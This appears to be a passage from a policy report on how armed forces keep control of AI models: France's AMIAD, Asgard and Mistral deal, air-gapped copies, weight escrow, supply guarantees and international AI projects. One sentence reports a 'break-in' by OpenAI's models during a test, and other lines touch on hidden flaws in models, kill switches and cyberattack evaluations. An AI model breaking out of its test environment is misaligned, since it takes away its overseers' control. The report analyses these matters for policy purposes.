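France had started long before the order. The armed forces ministry created a defence AI agency, AMIAD (Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense), in May 2024. Until then, each branch had mostly pursued its own projects. The ministry's *L'IA enjeux de défense* counts more than 400 uses of AI across the ministry, from ideas to tools already in service. AMIAD's job is to get more of them into service and coordinate the work.

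The agency also has its own AI supercomputer, called Asgard. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced in October 2024 that it had ordered the classified machine from a partnership of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, and Orange, the French telecoms group. Asgard stands on a protected military site at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris, and the ministry calls it the most powerful classified AI computer in Europe. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* describes its purpose as training and running models that cannot leave a secure environment. A team could train a model on years of intercepted messages without sending any of them to an outside company.

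France's armed forces ministry built a platform called GenIAl for everyday work. It opened in December 2024 and had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025. Like the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, it offers a chatbot and tools for translation and summaries, but it runs open-weight models on the ministry's own networks instead of relying on commercial models. Ministry staff regularly replace these models with newer ones. According to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*, the ministry gathered the skills in-house to avoid the delays and costs of contractors.

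The third part of the programme is Mistral AI, the Paris company that builds France's best-known language models. AMIAD and Mistral arranged to sign a memorandum in March 2025, and on December 16 that year the ministry concluded a framework agreement with the company, which sets the terms for later orders. The agreement lasts three years, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. All the armed forces can use it, as can public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission. AMIAD oversees the agreement.

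In a statement quoted by Marchandon, Mistral promised to run its software "on France's own infrastructure, ensuring full control over critical data and technologies". This should give the French forces strong control over secrecy and continuity, since no foreign company has to run the computers or see the questions. It is less certain that the forces will be able to modify the models themselves. Mistral will fine-tune its models on defence data and has said it will adapt them for the ministry, but this doesn't necessarily mean that military engineers will get the weights and permission to retrain them.

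By 2026 the work had moved beyond chatbots. In April, Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) listed joint research on robotics, on software built into equipment, and on models that handle images as well as text. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with one of AMIAD's technical directors, describes three uses of Mistral's technology: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, an experimental robotic unit. The first is office work that almost any good model could help with. A failure in either of the other two would matter much more, and the risk of a model being switched off from abroad would worry a commander most there. It isn't clear how far these two uses have got beyond trials.

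France is also trying to avoid depending on a single French supplier. In November La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026) reported that the state's arms procurement agency was rewriting its contract clauses. The agency wants weapons makers to deliver open systems that can accept AI from start-ups and AMIAD. That would let the forces replace a Mistral model without rebuilding the equipment around it.

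### How French is it?

For the French army's continued access to Mistral's models, the company's legal home matters more than its shareholders' nationality. Mistral is a French company under French law, but much of its money came from abroad. LeMagIT remarks that, given the origin of its main investors, it could have ended up under an American flag. Then in September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested 1.3 billion euros for 11 percent of the shares. Foreign shareholders can influence Mistral's strategy and might one day sell the company, but they can't order it to cut off the French army the way the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners.

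The dependence on American hardware is more serious. An American company helped build Asgard, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that developers use to train large models. Washington has restricted access to these chips before. Under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, much of eastern Europe would have had less access to advanced chips than western Europe. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

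A ban on chips, however, works much more slowly than a ban on a model. Fable 5 stopped working within hours. If the United States stopped selling chips to France tomorrow, Asgard and every model on it would keep running. Over the following years, though, parts would fail and French engineers would have to train the next model on ageing machines. France has therefore protected its access to existing models far better than its ability to train new ones.

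The open-weight models on GenIAl pose different risks, because some of the strongest come from American and Chinese developers. If the ministry uses one, the developer's government can't switch off a copy already running in a French military data centre, but it could persuade or order the developer to stop publishing new versions. The developer might also have trained hidden flaws into the model. That risk is small for summarising letters but much larger for ranking targets.

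### Building a model and adapting one

Governments call a model "national" whether it was trained from scratch or fine-tuned from existing weights. Training from scratch takes thousands of chips and costs more than most armed forces could afford. A small team can fine-tune a model in weeks, for example on a language that the original handles badly.

In France, Mistral builds models for the whole market, and the defence ministry pays to have them adapted. GenIAl's staff mostly choose, install and replace models that others have built. The French army has not had to pay for a frontier model from start to finish because Mistral also earns money from civilian customers, but few countries have a company like that to buy from.

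A military that adapts an existing model gains control over how it is used and modified, and can keep using it if it holds the weights. Building a model mainly adds control over replacing it. If the original developer stops publishing models, a military that can only adapt them has to keep improving an ageing one, while a military with a domestic developer can ask for a new one.

A domestic developer also answers to the military's own government, which can help but does not end disputes about use. Anthropic and the Pentagon are both American, and they still fell out over what the military could use Claude for. France's defense ministry could have the same dispute with Mistral, although it would have French law on its side and no foreign government could overrule it.

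### China, Israel and South Korea

China is the clearest case of a military that uses domestic models. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen tenders from that year in which military bodies referred to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, and one that referred to a model from Alibaba. Chinese commanders had little choice, since American developers would not sell to them. China has gone further than France in separating itself from American suppliers, but its military apparently still wanted American hardware. The same review found continued interest in Nvidia's chips, some of them under US export controls.

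Israel lost a service because of a decision by a company rather than a state. In August 2025 The Guardian, with two Israeli and Palestinian news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, had stored recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated the report and in September disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used, saying that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

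Microsoft's decision to cut off the unit in wartime is about as strong an example as supporters of national models could find. But according to The Guardian's sources, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, another American company. Months before Microsoft acted, the newspaper had also reported that the unit was training its own language model on intercepted Arabic. The unit seems to have wanted its own model because commercial ones were poor at spoken dialects, and to have been content with foreign storage as long as a company would sell it. A military can care as much about quality and price as about independence.

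South Korea's government has had to decide what counts as a national model. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build one in a mainly civilian programme. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, after finding that the team's model reused a trained component from Alibaba. Officials evidently thought that a model with foreign parts did not count as national, even if Korean engineers had built the rest and it ran on Korean computers. The French ministry, which runs open-weight models for 100,000 people, has a looser standard for everyday work.

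### Hosting and origin

Critics of these programmes object that "sovereign" often describes where a model runs and not who made it. A ministry can put a foreign model on a server in its own capital, give it a national name and announce that it has achieved independence. It would still depend on the foreign developer for the next version and for almost all information about how the model was trained. If that is all the word means, much of the money and rhetoric is devoted to data centres, and these countries are no closer to making a frontier model.

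The best reply is that most of these states mainly fear losing a model they already use, and hosting the model themselves removes that fear. Lutnick's order stopped Fable 5 because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled. If the French army had been running a copy at Mont-Valérien, the order would have made further deliveries illegal, but nobody in Washington could have switched that copy off. An officer in the middle of an operation needs today's model to keep working but can wait for next year's.

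Under France's rules, hosting foreign software in the military's own data centres only partly settles the question of control. LeMagIT reports that French forces may generally use software from outside Europe only for work that isn't sensitive and only in the military's own protected data centres. If hosting were enough, the first condition would be unnecessary. France also seems to worry about where its most sensitive software comes from, presumably because it wants to trust what the software contains and be sure of getting the next version.

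The argument also works only for countries with a developer of their own. LeMagIT reports that Luxembourg's army has signed an agreement with Mistral covering two contracts worth 44 million euros over five years. Mistral is French, and France could in principle order it to stop serving foreign customers. Luxembourg may reasonably trust France more than it trusts the United States, but it still depends on a foreign government. Most of the world's armed forces will also have to choose which foreign government to depend on, unless they can hold the model weights themselves or share in governing the supplier.

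## The case for foreign models run under national control

Some people think a country without a domestic AI developer like Mistral can still get most of what its military needs from a foreign model. It would run the model on computers its own forces control, and arrange in advance what happens if the supplier's government turns against the country.

### Who makes the argument

The most detailed version of this argument comes from Britain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the cost of the most advanced AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At that rate, a country that caught up with the leaders today would need 8 to 43 times the budget three years from now to stay level. The paper concludes that a middle-sized country can control where a model runs, which data it sees and how people use it, but can't train new models at the leaders'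 pace. Woodward and Rogoyski want Britain to run frontier models locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch", according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). Their paper, which has not been peer reviewed, is mainly about defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Tinline (2026) applies the idea to the military in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*. He accepts that Britain loses some sovereignty by using American technology, but thinks it can develop military AI without giving up its autonomy or its alliance with the United States. Australians have made similar proposals. Defence Connect's *Sovereignty, security and the AI chip question* recommends "managed interdependence", or securing American supply while spending national money on integration, applications and control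 of data.

In Germany, the argument comes largely from Google and BWI, the federal company that runs IT for the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces). BWI has bought a cloud system from Google, and both companies reject warnings that the deal makes the Bundeswehr dependent. In *Informationen zu VergabeBeschG, Cybersicherheit, Sovereign Cloud, AI-Mode*, a letter in the German parliament's lobbying register, Google wrote that the right degree of isolation depends on how sensitive the data and the work are. This position is reasonable, but it also serves Google's commercial interests because the company sells systems with several degrees of isolation.

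Some NATO commanders see no better choice than foreign AI. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the alliance's work on future capabilities, told Politico that Europe has no viable alternative to the battlefield AI of the American company Palantir, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. Vandier is French, and his own country has declined to adopt the system. Sir Richard Knighton, Britain's defence chief, said that the side that adopts technology faster will win (quoted in City AM's *UK defence chief*). He wasn't discussing foreign suppliers, but his point is a reason not to wait for a domestic model, since a country that spends five years building one needs another system in the meantime.

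### What Britain, Germany and NATO have bought

The British and German deals are for cloud computing, not frontier models, though either system could later run one.

In September 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence awarded Google a £400 million contract. Google Cloud (2025) describes an air-gapped system that keeps the ministry's critical data on British territory and under its direct control. Google also promised "responsible integration" of its AI and machine learning tools, but this doesn't commit either side to Gemini or any other particular model. Horton (2025) reports that Google will hire a specialist team in Britain to manage the technology. The ministry may therefore control its data but still need Google's staff to keep the system working.

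The Bundeswehr will get two physically separate Google clouds in its own data centres, isolated from Google's other systems. heise's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud* reports that one will handle open data and the other protected data. Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* gives the end of 2027 as the target for having both in operation. The contract covers the cloud platform. Google also sells Gemini for air-gapped systems, but buying the platform doesn't mean the Bundeswehr has decided to use it.

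The German system is called pCloudBw. Bitkom's *Multicloud im Militär* (2023) describes an early concept in which pCloudBw was the cloud architecture that the Bundeswehr would run itself, and Google was one of several outside providers that might supplement it. The Bundeswehr will still own the data centres, but it now plans to run Google's software in them.

NATO's purchase is different because it includes software that works with language models. On March 25, 2025, the alliance's IT agency, NCIA, completed a six-month process to buy Palantir's Maven Smart System for the command that runs NATO's operations (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). NATO and Palantir haven't disclosed the price, although Euronews reported a tender worth 480 million euros. Maven reached full technical capability on June 22, 2026, and has permission to run on NATO's classified network.

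Maven combines data from satellites, radar and older command systems into one picture for officers. NATO can plug in a model from any developer, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), which gives Mistral and Meta as examples and mentions plans for more. NATO didn't name the versions, so it isn't clear how close the models are to the frontier.

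Officers who use Maven seem to value it. 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Times, claims that 20 operators can now do analysis that once took about 2,000 specialists, but it gives no source for the comparison. Particle News' *NATO Mobility Chief Praises Palantir’s Maven Smart as Germany Splits on Adoption* reports that the German general Kai Rohrschneider called Maven's military value "enormous" in a newspaper interview and said member states may choose other software as long as it connects to NATO's.

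### Five safeguards

A military that depends on a foreign model can protect itself in at least five ways. The table rates each safeguard, used on its own, against the five elements of sovereign control. "Strong" means the military can act without anyone else's consent. "Partial" means the safeguard helps but another party can still block the military, and "weak" means the safeguard changes little.

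| Safeguard | Use | Continuity | Secrecy | Modification | Renewal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air-gapped copy of a closed model | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Several suppliers with tested switching | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| Open-weight model on the military's computers | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Weights held by a third party | Weak until release, then strong | Partial | Weak until release, then strong | Weak until release, then strong | Weak |
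| Supply guarantee between governments | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial |

No safeguard scores "strong" for renewal, because these safeguards are for countries that can't train their own frontier models, and such countries can't be sure of getting new ones.

#### Air-gapped copies

An air-gapped copy keeps working after a cut-off because the supplier has no connection through which to stop it, though a careful buyer would still check that the software doesn't need a licence key that expires. Google wrote in its letter that the air-gapped system it offers the Bundeswehr can in principle run without updates. But customers want updates. When the Australian Department of Defence (2025) signed a multi-year agreement for Google's air-gapped cloud, it listed "ongoing upgrades" among the benefits.

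How much a military loses by relying on an old copy of a model depends on the task. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. A military cut off from new models at the start of that period would have had one almost useless for this work, while its opponents' models kept improving. An analyst who uses a model to translate intercepts would have lost much less, because her old model would translate as well as before and she could load the new intercepts herself.

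Air-gapped copies score only "partial" for use in the table because the supplier's trained refusals remain in the model. They score "weak" for modification because the supplier can lock the weights even on a machine the customer owns.

Running the model domestically also makes the military responsible for containing it. Woodward and Rogoyski blame this summer's break-in by OpenAI's models on the people who set up the test rather than on the models. They add that any organisation can learn to contain a model on its own computers without owning a frontier model.

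#### Several suppliers

A military with several suppliers can switch to another when one withdraws or refuses a task. This gives it more freedom in how it uses AI, unless all its suppliers forbid the same use. Having several suppliers does not improve secrecy and can reduce it, since each supplier that hosts a model is another company that might see the military's questions.

The switch to a substitute model has to work in practice. The Pentagon had several willing suppliers and still needed seven months to replace Claude. An army could shorten that by doing its real work on the substitute for a week in every large exercise and fixing what breaks. NCIA is running a comparison of this kind for NATO's air command software. It has hired Anduril, Palantir and the French company Athea, and each will install its product in NATO's own environment to be tested on realistic missions, according to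 NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*.

NATO can probably replace Mistral's model with Meta's inside Maven without much trouble. Replacing Maven itself would be much harder, because NATO staff are building their own applications on it, and each one makes Maven more useful and more difficult to give up. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that staff had built almost 50 applications and that the American colonel in charge expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year.

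In June 2026 a British parliamentary committee asked the Ministry of Defence to explain why it had given Palantir a £240 million contract without competition, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

Continuity is rated only "partial" because Washington could restrict all the American suppliers at once. Mistral's presence in Maven therefore matters even if Meta's model is just as good, because Mistral is French.

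#### Open-weight models

A military gets more control from downloading an open-weight model than from any of the other safeguards, because it can keep and retrain the model without anyone's consent. The main drawbacks are the model's lower quality and the cost of the computers to run it.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, trailed the best closed models when British and American government testers compared their ability to carry out cyberattacks. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A harder test used 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. The top closed models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and K3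 in none.

The gap may be smaller for ordinary customers, because the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards. Cyberattack is also only one military task, and a logistics officer might hardly notice the difference.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so a military needs a substantial data centre to run K3 for many users.

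Politics may also limit open-weight models as a fallback. Some of the strongest are Chinese, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. The University of Surrey warns that if Washington asked its allies to do the same, one government would control both a country's main supply and its fallback. The ally would still have its copy of the model, but using it might damage relations with Washington. American open-weight models would reduce the problem. TechSpot reports that Nvidia offers its open Nemotron models to the Pentagon. An ally could keep a copy of those too, but it would have no right to the next version.

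#### Weights held by a third party

Software companies sometimes put their source code in escrow, leaving it with an independent agent who gives it to the customer if the company goes bankrupt. A military could ask for the same arrangement for a model's weights. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that some frontier developers depend on huge investment and could fail for ordinary business reasons. Escrow would address that worry, though it isn't among their five recommendations.

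Suppose Norway's defence ministry uses an American model in the developer's cloud. The developer gives an escrow agent in Switzerland a copy of each new version's weights and the software to run them. The agent checks that the files work by running the copy on test questions and comparing its answers with the live model's. The contract says that Norway gets the weights if the developer goes bankrupt or stops the service for 14 days. Norway keeps enough computers ready to run the model, because the weights would be useless on arrival without them.

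Escrow works well against bankruptcy but less well against a hostile government. If the escrow agent were in California, the US Commerce Department could forbid release of the weights just when Norway needed them. The agent therefore has to be abroad, but depositing readable weights there is probably an export in itself, so the developer may need the US government's permission first. Escrow scores "partial" for continuity because it would protect Norway against an American order only if an earlier American government had agreed to let the weights leave the country.

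The developer would also object, because its weights are its most valuable property and a thief who copied them from the agent could use them to compete with it. It would probably be more willing to deposit a year-old model than its newest one. Until the agent releases the weights, the military has no more control over the model's use, secrecy or modification than any other cloud customer.

#### Supply guarantees

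Woodward and Rogoyski want states to negotiate access with each other instead of relying on contracts with companies. A guarantee between states would settle access before a crisis, whereas Britain asked for its exemption from the June order only after the order had taken effect. The guarantee could exempt named defence users from export licences and promise them new versions when the home country's military gets them. It could also require notice of any restriction, though a month's notice would help little if replacing a model takes seven months.

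No court can make the United States deliver a model to an ally, and a new president can abandon an old promise. A guarantee of access is therefore about as strong as the ally's ability to withhold something in return. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* urges Australia to work on securing access and argues that it has "cards to play". The United States also has a selfish reason to guarantee access. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system because the United States might deny it the GPS signal, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect unexplained restrictions on AI to cause the same costly duplication.

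A guarantee of supply also has to cover service that gets worse without being cut off. In October 2026 Ukraine reported that terminals for Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service, had stopped working on fast-moving vehicles, which made it harder to use interceptor drones. Elon Musk wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide on any limits. Trump replied that "it wasn't me". Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, but nobody has established one. With a written guarantee, an ally would at least know which government was responsible for keeping the service working.

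### The law follows the supplier

Critics object that American law applies to an American company wherever its servers are. In heise's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr*, the Green politician Konstantin von Notz recalls that Microsoft blocked the email account of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, reportedly because of US sanctions. He fears something similar could happen to a military, with far worse results. Arne Schönbohm, a former head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, thinks the Bundeswehr should use German companies such as SAP instead of Google.

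Khan's email ran on Microsoft's computers, which made it easy to block. Google can't block a machine it has no connection to. Disconnection also protects data. The US Cloud Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even if it is stored abroad, and British MPs listed this among the risks of relying on such companies. But Google can't hand over intercepts that have never left a Bundeswehr data centre.

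The objection is much stronger for work the supplier still has to do. Washington could forbid Google to send engineers, security fixes or new versions, and the German system would slowly become less safe and less useful. In theory, it could also order a company to hide something in an update. techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* argues that a military which can't test a system for failures itself must rely on the seller's word. Britain and Germany could build the ability to run those tests for far less than the price of a frontier model, and they would need it for a domestic model too.

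On October 21 Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, said of Maven that "there are no kill switches" and that neither Palantir nor the US government can turn it off (The Vanguard USA, *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch*, 2026). Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu para operações* (2026) rightly describes this as the company's assurance, not an independent technical finding. NATO could test much of this claim by disconnecting Maven from outside networks during an exercise, sending the Palantir staff home and seeing how long its own people can keep the system running.

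Such assurances don't seem to have satisfied Germany. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who leads its cyber command, ruled out a Maven purchase in April and said that letting industry staff see national German datasets was "out of the question". Mosley responds that the customer decides whether Palantir staff take part, and that any who do are cleared citizens of that country. The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival to Palantir’s* describes a declaration in which the two governments agreed to examine a shared European system, starting from France's Arcadia command software.

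Yet the Bundeswehr is going ahead with Google. It may be more comfortable with a supplier that provides infrastructure than with one whose staff might work on its data. Its choices suggest that a military can reject one American company as too intrusive and accept another under strict conditions.

### What an internationally governed supplier could offer

A supplier governed by several states could offer air-gapped copies on much the same terms as Google. The member states would have to trust each other to guard their copies, since a spy could steal the model they all use by succeeding in just one country. Some members might also object that they couldn't see what the others' armies were asking the model. Locked hardware would prevent a member from retraining the model, but not from using it in a way the members had agreed to forbid.

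Escrow might suit such a body better than it suits a company. Five members, say, could each hold part of the key to an encrypted copy of the weights, and any three could release it to a member that had lost service. No single government could then block the release, as long as the copy and enough of the key were outside its territory. The members would probably argue most about the conditions for release, which nobody could reverse. A country that expects to be cut off during an unpopular war would want release to be automatic, while its neighbours might insist on a vote.

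Most members would probably refuse to publish the weights, because their rivals could download them too. They could still share the weights privately with members' armed forces, which would give those forces nearly as much control. But a member that joined a civilian project to keep AI out of weapons might veto private sharing as well.

The body's biggest advantage would be guaranteed supply. Its founding treaty could forbid the country that hosts its computers and staff to apply export controls to other members, which no company can promise. The treaty could also give every member each new version on the same day. That would improve renewal more than any arrangement now available to an American company's foreign customers, although members could still disagree about whether to release a version at all. The promise not to apply export controls would be the hardest for the host to make, because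 governments rarely give up emergency powers over technology on their own soil. If the host were the United States, it would be giving up the power it used in June 2026.

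## The case that a joint civilian project could serve or coexist with militaries

Some people who have designed joint AI projects want to prevent an AI catastrophe, some want Europe to have an AI industry, and some want to stop any one country from controlling the most powerful systems. Most were not trying to guarantee armies a supply of models, and their plans leave open much of how a joint project would serve or coexist with militaries.

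### The proposals and what they leave out

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose making one highly secure laboratory the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They suggest the United States and China as possible champions, and cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a huge project can keep secrets. They don't discuss whether members' armed forces could use the laboratory's models.

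The "CERN for AI" plans take their name from the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes an institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Its founders would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The plan has rules for licensing models and expelling members, but no provision for defense ministries.

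The idea has some official support. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Commission's later plan, RAISE, is mostly about AI for science. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that published the Petropoulos plan, thinks RAISE could become the research part of a CERN for AI. Two academics, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, call for a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found an actual CERN for AI in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.

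Forethought, a research organisation, prefers a project led by the United States. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) bases the design on Intelsat, the body that Western governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds a draft treaty, which its author expects to be wrong in many specifics. The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would develop the models under contract. The treaty has no clause on armed forces' access either, although several of its rules would affect them.

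### Four relations between a project and armed forces

Founders could settle the military question in four ways.

| Relation | How a ministry would get a model | Who could refuse | What the ministry would control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No military access | It wouldn't, unless the project published the weights | The founding treaty would rule it out | Nothing |
| Defensive tasks only | As a service on the project's computers | The project's staff and its board | At most a share in renewal, through its government's vote |
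| Licensed copies | As weights for its own computers | The board | Continuity and secrecy, modification and use as far as the licence allows, and a share in renewal |
| Monopoly on frontier training | Only from the project | The board, and the ministry couldn't build a substitute | Whatever the project's access rules give it |

A monopoly can be combined with any of the other three arrangements because it limits what a ministry may build but not what the project may give the ministry.

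### No military access

CERN is the obvious precedent for a ban on military work. Under its convention, it shall have "no concern with work for military requirements". *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) quotes that passage in arguing that research bodies should commit to civilian work. CERN also rules out military and defense uses of the technologies it offers to industry.

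An AI project would also struggle to copy CERN's openness. Petropoulos and colleagues want their proposed institution to begin by publishing its models so that small companies can build on them. Armies could download those models too, as Chinese military bodies seem to have done with DeepSeek's. To prevent military use, a project would have to guard its weights and screen its customers.

The joint project would also have to decide whether the ban applied to military customers or to military uses. A ban on customers is easier to enforce, but it would stop a defense ministry from using the model to process pensions. A ban on uses would allow that, but somebody would have to sort the ministry's requests. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would distinguish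 military from civilian applications. That distinction is easy to make for a pension form and a target list, but much harder for a railway timetable that an army wants to use for moving tanks.

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that AI might one day monitor the project's base models for military use, though they call this far from certain. Monitoring would be most practical where the project ran the models on its own computers and could see the requests.

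A strict ban would also go against recent policy in Europe. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* describes a January 2024 European Commission paper that called for more research with both civil and military aims, and a German research ministry paper from two months later that favoured closer cooperation between civilian and military institutes. Governments that hold this view may not want to spend €30 billion on a laboratory that their armed forces can't use.

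Most defense ministries could accept a ban on military use, because they could still buy from companies or adapt open-weight models, as they do now. But the project would then not reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers, and a country that wanted sovereign control would still have to pay for it separately.

### Defensive tasks only

The CERN for AI plans partly support a defensive role. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues write in *CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the same think tank, that a joint European effort could help produce "AI-assisted responses to external threats" in areas such as cyberwarfare. Petropoulos and colleagues list AI for cybersecurity among the institution's possible programmes. They warn that others could use this work for attacks, so they would assign it to in-house teams with very little outside collaboration.

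Suppose the British defense ministry sends the project the software from its routers and asks the model to look for flaws. The model finds one, and the ministry repairs its own routers. But if a hostile navy uses the same routers, the ministry now also knows a way into that navy's network. The project cannot tell from the request whether the ministry wants to fix the flaw, exploit it, or both.

Tasks outside cybersecurity raise a different problem, because the founders would have to decide whether "defensive" describes the war or the task. Suppose an analyst wants to know which fuel depots an enemy brigade depends on. If the brigade is about to invade her country, she is helping to defend it, but the answer is a list of bombing targets. If "defensive" describes the war, the board may have to rule on who started it, and members with different allies could disagree for months.

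Under this arrangement a ministry would have little more control than an ordinary cloud customer. The founders could improve on this by giving out narrow tools, such as a small model that only recognises malicious software. A ministry could run such a tool on a classified network, and the project wouldn't have to worry much about what else the tool might do. Such a tool wouldn't help the analyst, who needs a general model.

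### Licensed copies for member states

The Petropoulos plan would release models in three stages, which would give a defense ministry very different degrees of control. The institution would publish its early models. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to "qualified firms" in return for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers, and customers would send it queries.

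A ministry could download an early model and would then control everything except renewal. The plan mentions only firms at the licensing stage, so the ministry would need a change to the rules or a defense contractor that qualified. At the last stage it would be a cloud customer again. The ministry would therefore have less control as the models improved, even though it would want the better models more.

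The founders could write a different rule that gives each member's armed forces the weights of every version to run on their own computers. The project couldn't detect a breach of the licence from outside, but it could punish a breach it learned about. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the institution suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it. An army that broke its licence might therefore keep the model it had but receive no later versions.

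In the Petropoulos plan, a board of political representatives would approve important decisions about releasing models by a supermajority weighted partly by each country's investment. Forethought's more specific rules would give the United States 52 percent of the votes and the eight other founders a total of 15 percent. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone, since they need only a simple majority, and could veto major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, which need two-thirds.

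The two versions of Forethought's rule differ on how much power the other founders would have. In the main text, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four could block it. The draft treaty omits this condition, so if only the founders' shares carried votes at the start, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78 percent, and could pass major decisions by itself.

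To prevent the United States from seizing the model, Forethought also wants to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. The encryption would also keep the British or German army from running a copy without that agreement. Every founding government would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If each government could use them alone, New Zealand could interrupt a model that the Pentagon was using in a war. A military that relied on the project's own computers would have less assurance of uninterrupted service than most cloud customers have today.

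These rules suit a project meant to prevent any one state from misusing very powerful AI. To supply militaries, the founders would need a separate rule allowing weights to leave the shared lock in ordinary times, perhaps for models a generation behind the newest.

### A monopoly on frontier training

Hausenloy and colleagues would forbid all advanced AI development outside the laboratory they propose. They suggest limiting each training run to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a tenth of Juijn and colleagues' figure for GPT-4. A ministry could keep a narrow system that reads satellite images, but it couldn't train a general model as large as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the plan and calls for "national-security grade standards" in the laboratory, including clearances and an isolated network.

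Under the Hausenloy plan, even member states wouldn't automatically learn what the laboratory found, because its staff would vet research before sharing it. Members would first receive scientific results, such as medical discoveries, and would get general-purpose systems later, once the laboratory judged them safe. A defense ministry would give up the right to build a frontier model in exchange for one that might arrive years later, and nobody has written the terms on which it would be provided.

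Forethought's ban leaves more room for national programmes. Members could freely train models with up to 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the Hausenloy limit. Above that they would need approval, and inspectors would check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. According to one paper in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities and encourage useful ones, which might also reduce the incentive to race. France could then train a large model for its navy as long as the model was no good at designing better AI. It is uncertain whether anyone can separate military skills from AI research skills, since a model that writes excellent software for a warship can probably write software for AI research as well.

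Military computers would also be the hardest to inspect. Hausenloy and colleagues would enforce their limit mainly through commercial cloud companies, which already know how large their customers' training runs are, but France's classified Asgard supercomputer doesn't belong to one. The proposal also calls for tracking advanced chips. That would show roughly how much computing power an army had bought, but not what the army was doing with it.

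### Why a defense ministry might accept

Armed forces already depend on models that they neither designed nor fully understand, and the Pentagon agreed to filters that OpenAI controls. A defense ministry that accepts a company's engineers and filters might also accept those of an international project, particularly if it could run the model on its own computers.

The project might also have the best model. Forethought wants it to fund training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, while its members stop competing runs. If that worked, a defense ministry that stayed out to remain independent would be choosing a weaker model, which few commanders would want in a war.

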